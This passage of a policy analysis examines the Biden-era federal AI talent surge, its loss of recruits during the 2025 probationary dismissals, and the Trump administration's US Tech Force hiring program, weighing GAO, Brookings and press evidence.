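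The bill would put much of Pahlka's and FAS's advice into law. But according to the same summary, a waiver would let agencies keep relying mainly on automated self-assessments, the practice Pahlka most wanted to end, and agencies could use shared tests that nobody had validated. The bill would also permit talent teams without funding them, which was the weakness FAS found in the earlier ones.

Congress has made little visible progress on the AI Talent Act. The House referred its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *AI Talent Act* lists no later action.

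### Security clearances

Every federal recruit goes through a background check, but only those who will handle classified information need a security clearance. Candidates cannot apply for one themselves. The agency first decides that the position requires access, and the recruit then fills out a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the recruit. Officials then grant or refuse the clearance based on the findings. Someone who already holds a clearance can often transfer it to a new agency, which is called reciprocity.

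These steps can hold up a hire after the agency has chosen a candidate. For jobs in its Cybersecurity Service, DHS requires applicants to pass the investigation before it places them. This may explain part of the gap between the 345 offers and the 189 people who had started work by May 2024. Some of the others were probably still under investigation, and some may have refused the offer or failed the checks.

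GAO's *DHS Hiring* examined 13 priority positions across the department and found that nine missed their average hiring-time targets in fiscal year 2022. Hiring times varied partly because some positions required extra vetting, such as a polygraph or a medical exam. But some of the department's components measured hiring time from the job announcement and others from the receipt of applications, so DHS could not reliably compare their delays.

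There is very little evidence that clearances held back the AI talent surge in particular. None of the Task Force's ten recommendations concerned them, and Pahlka attributed the long waits to other parts of the process. Much of the civilian work, such as improving benefit services or writing rules on algorithmic bias, probably didn't require access to classified information. Clearances may have mattered much more for Defense and the intelligence agencies, whose hires are mostly missing from the published totals.

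These barriers are a greater concern in an emergency. LawAI argued that in an AI-related national security crisis "days matter", while federal hiring typically takes months. Because AI changes so quickly, the government would also need outside experts with current knowledge, but only for a short time. LawAI therefore treats crisis mobilization as a separate task from filling permanent jobs. An agency could waive the ranking of candidates and interview one the same afternoon, but a background investigation is much harder to shorten.

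One way around the clearance delay is to rehire people who have already been cleared. Hartwig proposed that employees who leave critical roles with good reviews could join a pool for rapid rehiring, and that the government could maintain their clearances as an incentive. The pool could be large, since 45% of the science and technology staff who left large agencies between 2020 and 2024 quit rather than retired.

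## The view that the surge did not last, and the Trump administration's answer

When the Trump administration began cutting federal staff in February 2025, nobody hired in the AI talent surge had been in the job for more than about sixteen months. Former officials say most of these recruits were gone by late April. The administration answers that the government lacked technical skills long before 2025 and that its hiring program, the US Tech Force, addresses the shortage.

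### Why the new hires were easy to remove

Probation in most federal jobs lasts one or two years, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), and Brookings puts the maximum at three. By February 2025, surge hires with a one-year probation had finished it only if they started before February 2024. Any surge hire with a two-year probation was still on it.

Until 2025, an agency deciding whether to keep a probationary employee had to consider whether the person's performance or conduct was unsatisfactory. In January 2025 OPM told agencies to identify their probationary employees and decide whom to retain, and many agencies began dismissals the next month. On April 24 Trump reversed the default with an order that ends a probationary employee's job unless the agency certifies, in the last 30 days of probation, that keeping the person is in the public interest. The employee has to show that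 it is. A surge hire who was not dismissed in February could therefore still lose the job because the agency did not certify.

The courts gave dismissed employees little lasting help. Judges at first ordered agencies to reinstate them, but the Supreme Court put those orders on hold. In September 2025 a federal court in California ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their probationary staff, and the government appealed.

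In a TIME article, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, Bennett (2025) reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) fired hundreds of recent technology hires along with thousands of other probationary and fixed-term employees. DOGE was the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led for the first four months of Trump's second term.

The Trump administration also closed or repurposed some of the teams that employed technologists. On his first day in office, Trump turned the US Digital Service into the home of DOGE. Many of its staff quit or lost their jobs over the following months, and about 50 remained in December 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). In March 2025, the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy.

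These two closures got the most attention, but they probably involved few surge hires. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force had expected only a handful of AI hires at the Digital Service, and it did not list 18F among its hiring routes. The reported breakup of the Homeland Security AI Corps was a bigger loss to the surge.

### How many surge hires left

Several former officials told Bennett that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the more than 200 AI experts hired under Biden. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who joined the Biden administration in early 2024 and helped hire about 250 of them, gave the only specific estimate. Quirarte believed that about 10%, or roughly 25 people, were still in government in April 2025. The White House and its budget office did not respond to Bennett's requests for comment.

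Quirarte knew these recruits better than almost anyone. But she resigned around February 12, 23 days into the new administration, so she left before most of the dismissals and presumably heard about them from former colleagues.

A year later, Brookings was more cautious, writing that some technical talent had clearly gone but that it was "unclear how much" of the newly hired AI talent the government lost because these employees were easier to remove. OPM has no separate job series for AI staff, so the question is hard to answer from its workforce data. Agencies also rehired some people, and Brookings noted in its work on the wider cuts that the government has no official tracker of them.

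GAO's data on probationary staff allow a rough check of Quirarte's claim. At 11 agencies with health and safety missions, about 19% of probationary employees left during 2025, compared with 15% of all employees. Of the probationary employees who left, nearly four fifths resigned, retired or took a deferred resignation offer, and agencies forced out about 18%. Departure rates for probationary employees ranged from about 14% at Defense to nearly 42% at Agriculture. If Quirarte is right, surge hires left at more than twice Agriculture's rate, and in four months rather than twelve.

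That is possible, because GAO's figures cover every occupation and leave out the General Services Administration, which employed many of the technologists. The figures also mix new recruits with long-serving staff on probation after a promotion to supervisor.

The 10% figure may be too low for another reason. In July 2026 the US Digital Corps graduated its largest class so far (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). These were probably the fellows who started in 2024, when the Task Force planned to bring in 52 for AI and AI-enabling work. If most of those 52 finished, they would outnumber the 25 or so recruits who stayed by Quirarte's estimate. The surge very likely lost a large share of its recruits, but the claim that it lost nearly all of them rests on one person's estimate.

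### Losses among other technical staff

Far more technologists left the government in 2025 than the surge ever hired. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) used OPM data to count 19,519 departures from jobs in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications between January 20 and December 31, 2025. After new hires, the net loss was 17,228. Even if all 250 or so surge hires had worked in these occupations and left, they would make up a little over 1% of the departures.

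Layoffs accounted for about 450 of the 19,519 departures. The rest include people who retired, resigned or accepted the deferred resignation offer. The administration emphasizes that most departures in 2025 were not layoffs. Many former employees reply that they resigned because their workplaces had become toxic or because they expected to be laid off if they stayed. The figure of 450 may leave out some people whom agencies fired during probation, because GAO treats those terminations as separate from layoffs.

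A data scientist who had left the DHS AI Corps described such a resignation in *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out*, a 2025 post in the newsletter of the public policy professor Donald Moynihan. The department had hired the data scientist for a fully remote job, then told the team to work five days a week in an office without enough space for them or be fired. The commute was 75 minutes each way. The data scientist still supported clearer job titles, skills tests and shared lists of candidates, but thought they would achieve little while the government was driving out the technologists it already had. Mission and stability had been the government's main attractions for recruits, and the cuts had damaged both.

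The consequences for AI work are clearest at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which GAO audited in March 2026. Officials in the agency's research and analytics group told GAO that they had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS had not identified the skills it needed for AI and had no plan to close the gaps. Its inventory of AI uses had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, and 77 of those were still in development. GAO concluded that the staff losses, the lack of a plan and the agency's ambitions together made the AI projects more likely to fail.

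GAO did not report how many of the 63 were surge hires, and an agency that had used AI for years would have had many longer-serving specialists. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to write an AI workforce plan. Earlier that month, however, IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano had told a House committee that he felt good about the number of employees he had, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

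Agencies that buy their AI also need specialists. In interviews for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made it harder to buy AI. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to support decisions on benefits struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors. A Homeland Security team buying a tool to detect unusual network activity could not get enough time from data scientists and cybersecurity experts, which delayed its work.

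The shortage GAO found weakens the argument that agencies need few engineers because contractors build most of their systems. But it is poor evidence about the effect of the 2025 cuts, because GAO began the audit in October 2024, some of the purchases dated back to 2018, and GAO did not attribute the shortage to the departures. The surge may never have fixed the shortage.

### What the Trump administration kept

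Trump revoked Biden's order, but his budget office preserved much of what agencies had built under it. Brookings found that the new policies kept the chief AI officers, the public inventories of AI uses and the procurement reforms. OPM had set its direct hire authority for AI jobs to last through 2028. In April 2026, Brookings urged agencies to keep using direct hiring for these roles and perhaps expand it.

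The Trump administration also kept the aim of hiring AI talent. On April 3, 2025, while the dismissals were still under way, budget director Russell Vought told agencies to recruit people who had designed, deployed and scaled AI systems. Brookings points out that Biden's order had built on one from Trump's first term that called for more AI talent in government. This continuity makes the loss of the surge's recruits harder to explain as a policy choice. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) treats the loss as a side effect of rapid staff cuts, which removed people who were working toward the administration's own goals.

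### The administration's case

OPM director Scott Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that the government had "faced persistent gaps in critical tech skills for years". The record supports him, since even at the height of the surge agencies reported needing hundreds more people than they planned to hire, and GAO had criticized their workforce planning since 2023. But a long-standing shortage does not justify making it worse, and Kupor did not address the net loss of 17,228 people in his statement.

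In January 2026, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was asked whether it had been a mistake to let so many technologists go. He acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but argued that disruption is "not intrinsically a bad thing". He said it was too early to judge the result and that the government had not seen widespread major system failures.

Nextgov/FCW reported mostly gradual damage from the departures. They stalled the overhaul of a public health system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis, slowed the modernization of important tax systems, and put a health benefits program for postal workers at risk of operational failure. Barbaccia could still be right that nothing major had broken by January 2026, because a delayed upgrade can take years to cause a visible failure.

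Kupor and his critics also disagree about whether the cuts scared off future recruits. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's AI initiative office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now think twice about working for the government. When Nextgov/FCW asked Kupor whether the headlines about layoffs had hurt recruitment, he said "unequivocally no". Asked whether the layoffs had ever gone too far, he said that this was "unfortunately" an unsurprising outcome and that officials had done the best they could with the information they had.

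### The US Tech Force

OPM announced the US Tech Force on December 15, 2025. It planned to recruit a first group of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year jobs in agencies at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The top of that range is about the General Schedule's maximum, so the program partly addresses the complaint that federal pay is too low. Experienced managers would join on leave from technology companies. About 20 companies had signed up at the launch, including Palantir, Meta, Oracle and xAI.

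The program resembles parts of the surge. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, OPM recruits and assesses candidates, and agencies choose from shared job announcements and hire through Schedule A, which OPM had also used in the surge. Agencies have to pay for the recruits from their own budgets, which the institute warned could delay hiring. It recommended that Congress provide dedicated money, as the Task Force had recommended for the surge.

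OPM hoped to place a pilot group by the spring of 2026 and the full 1,000 by September. Figures from Nextgov/FCW and FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) show that it fell well short.

| 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| February | 6,000 applications received |
| April | OPM begins offering candidates to agencies |
| May | About 200 hired, of whom 10 had started work |
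| June | About 60 at work |
| November | About 500 at work |

Kupor gave the last figure at a conference on November 17 and said the program was "going really well". An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the program would meet its goal. Between June and mid-November, about 440 people started work, or nearly 90 a month. At that rate the Tech Force would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2027.

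After eleven months, the Tech Force had roughly twice the surge's first-year total, which included non-engineers. Not all of the Tech Force's engineers work on AI, since the program also recruits for cybersecurity, data analytics and general software engineering. The number is also small compared with the losses, as 500 people would replace about 3% of the government's net loss of technologists in 2025.

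The application numbers don't clearly settle the argument about recruitment. The Tech Force attracted six applicants for each place, which is a healthy number, but the AI Corps had attracted about 280. The two programs may have demanded different amounts of effort from applicants, and most of the Tech Force's places are for people early in their careers.

The Tech Force has also met some of the obstacles that slowed the surge. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding still took a long time even when the program supplied the candidates. In August Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security reviews of cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring for the program difficult. He was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post. These accounts strengthen the view that hiring procedures held back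 the surge, because the Tech Force had a different administration, higher pay and strong White House support, and still needed most of a year to place half the people it was aiming for.

There is little public evidence yet about the quality of Tech Force's work. At an OPM roundtable, leaders from Defense, the Treasury and Health and Human Services presented examples of Tech Force staff helping to modernize their systems. OPM held the event to promote its own program, so the examples are at best a starting point for an evaluation.

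### Objections to the Tech Force

Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, welcomed the new hiring but objected that some of the administration's programs duplicated teams it had just closed. In a January 2026 report, which MeriTalk (2026) covered, the Partnership argued that keeping the earlier programs "may have been more efficient and cost-effective" than paying to create a new one. Moynihan told Nextgov/FCW that the government needed technologists partly because DOGE had driven out talented people who already worked there.

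Kupor replied that the Tech Force is a different kind of program. In Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025), he explained that the Digital Service brought people in project by project, whereas Tech Force staff are full-time agency employees who work on their agency leaders' priorities. He also stressed the Tech Force's larger scale. The distinction holds for the Digital Service and 18F, but less well for the surge, because agencies hired most of the surge's recruits themselves. It also does not address the Partnership's point about cost, because OPM could have built the Tech Force without closing the older teams.

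A more serious criticism is that the administration will hire for political loyalty. Stier told reporters in January 2026 that he feared it would replace departing civil servants with loyalists. Moynihan worried that the Tech Force could repeat DOGE's early days by bringing in people who do not understand or respect the legal limits on public-sector work. OPM states on the program's website that the Tech Force has no "political mission". Both critics made their predictions before the program had put anyone to work, and Stier was talking about federal hiring in general. Tech Force teams report directly to agency heads or their designees, which gives the concern some basis, but this reporting line is not evidence that OPM has chosen recruits for their politics.

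Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, asked what rules would prevent conflicts of interest among managers who are on leave from technology companies and can keep their stock. Kupor told reporters that OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues" and did not expect them to keep people from joining. That addresses recruitment but not Shriver's question about how the government would protect itself. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the ordinary federal conflict-of-interest rules apply to these managers and that agencies' ethics offices may have to review problems case by case.

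The best-supported objection concerns the two-year terms. Stier doubted that an outside team that "parachutes in for a short period" could bring lasting improvement, and thought agencies should invest in employees who know their programs and how government works. Brookings pointed out that permanent staff who dislike a new system can wait for the temporary technologists to leave. It wants more permanent technologists working alongside the temporary ones, to handle work such as procurement and to retain what each group has learned. Much the same criticism applies to the surge, which relied partly on fellowships and temporary appointments.

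The Tech Force could meet this objection if many of its members stay in government after their terms. The Institute for Law & AI suggested letting those who complete the program take permanent federal jobs without competing against the public, a benefit Peace Corps volunteers already have. In November 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on a new House bill to speed up such moves. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that OPM is also planning separate tracks for individual departments. The first members' two-year terms began in spring 2026 and will end in spring 2028.
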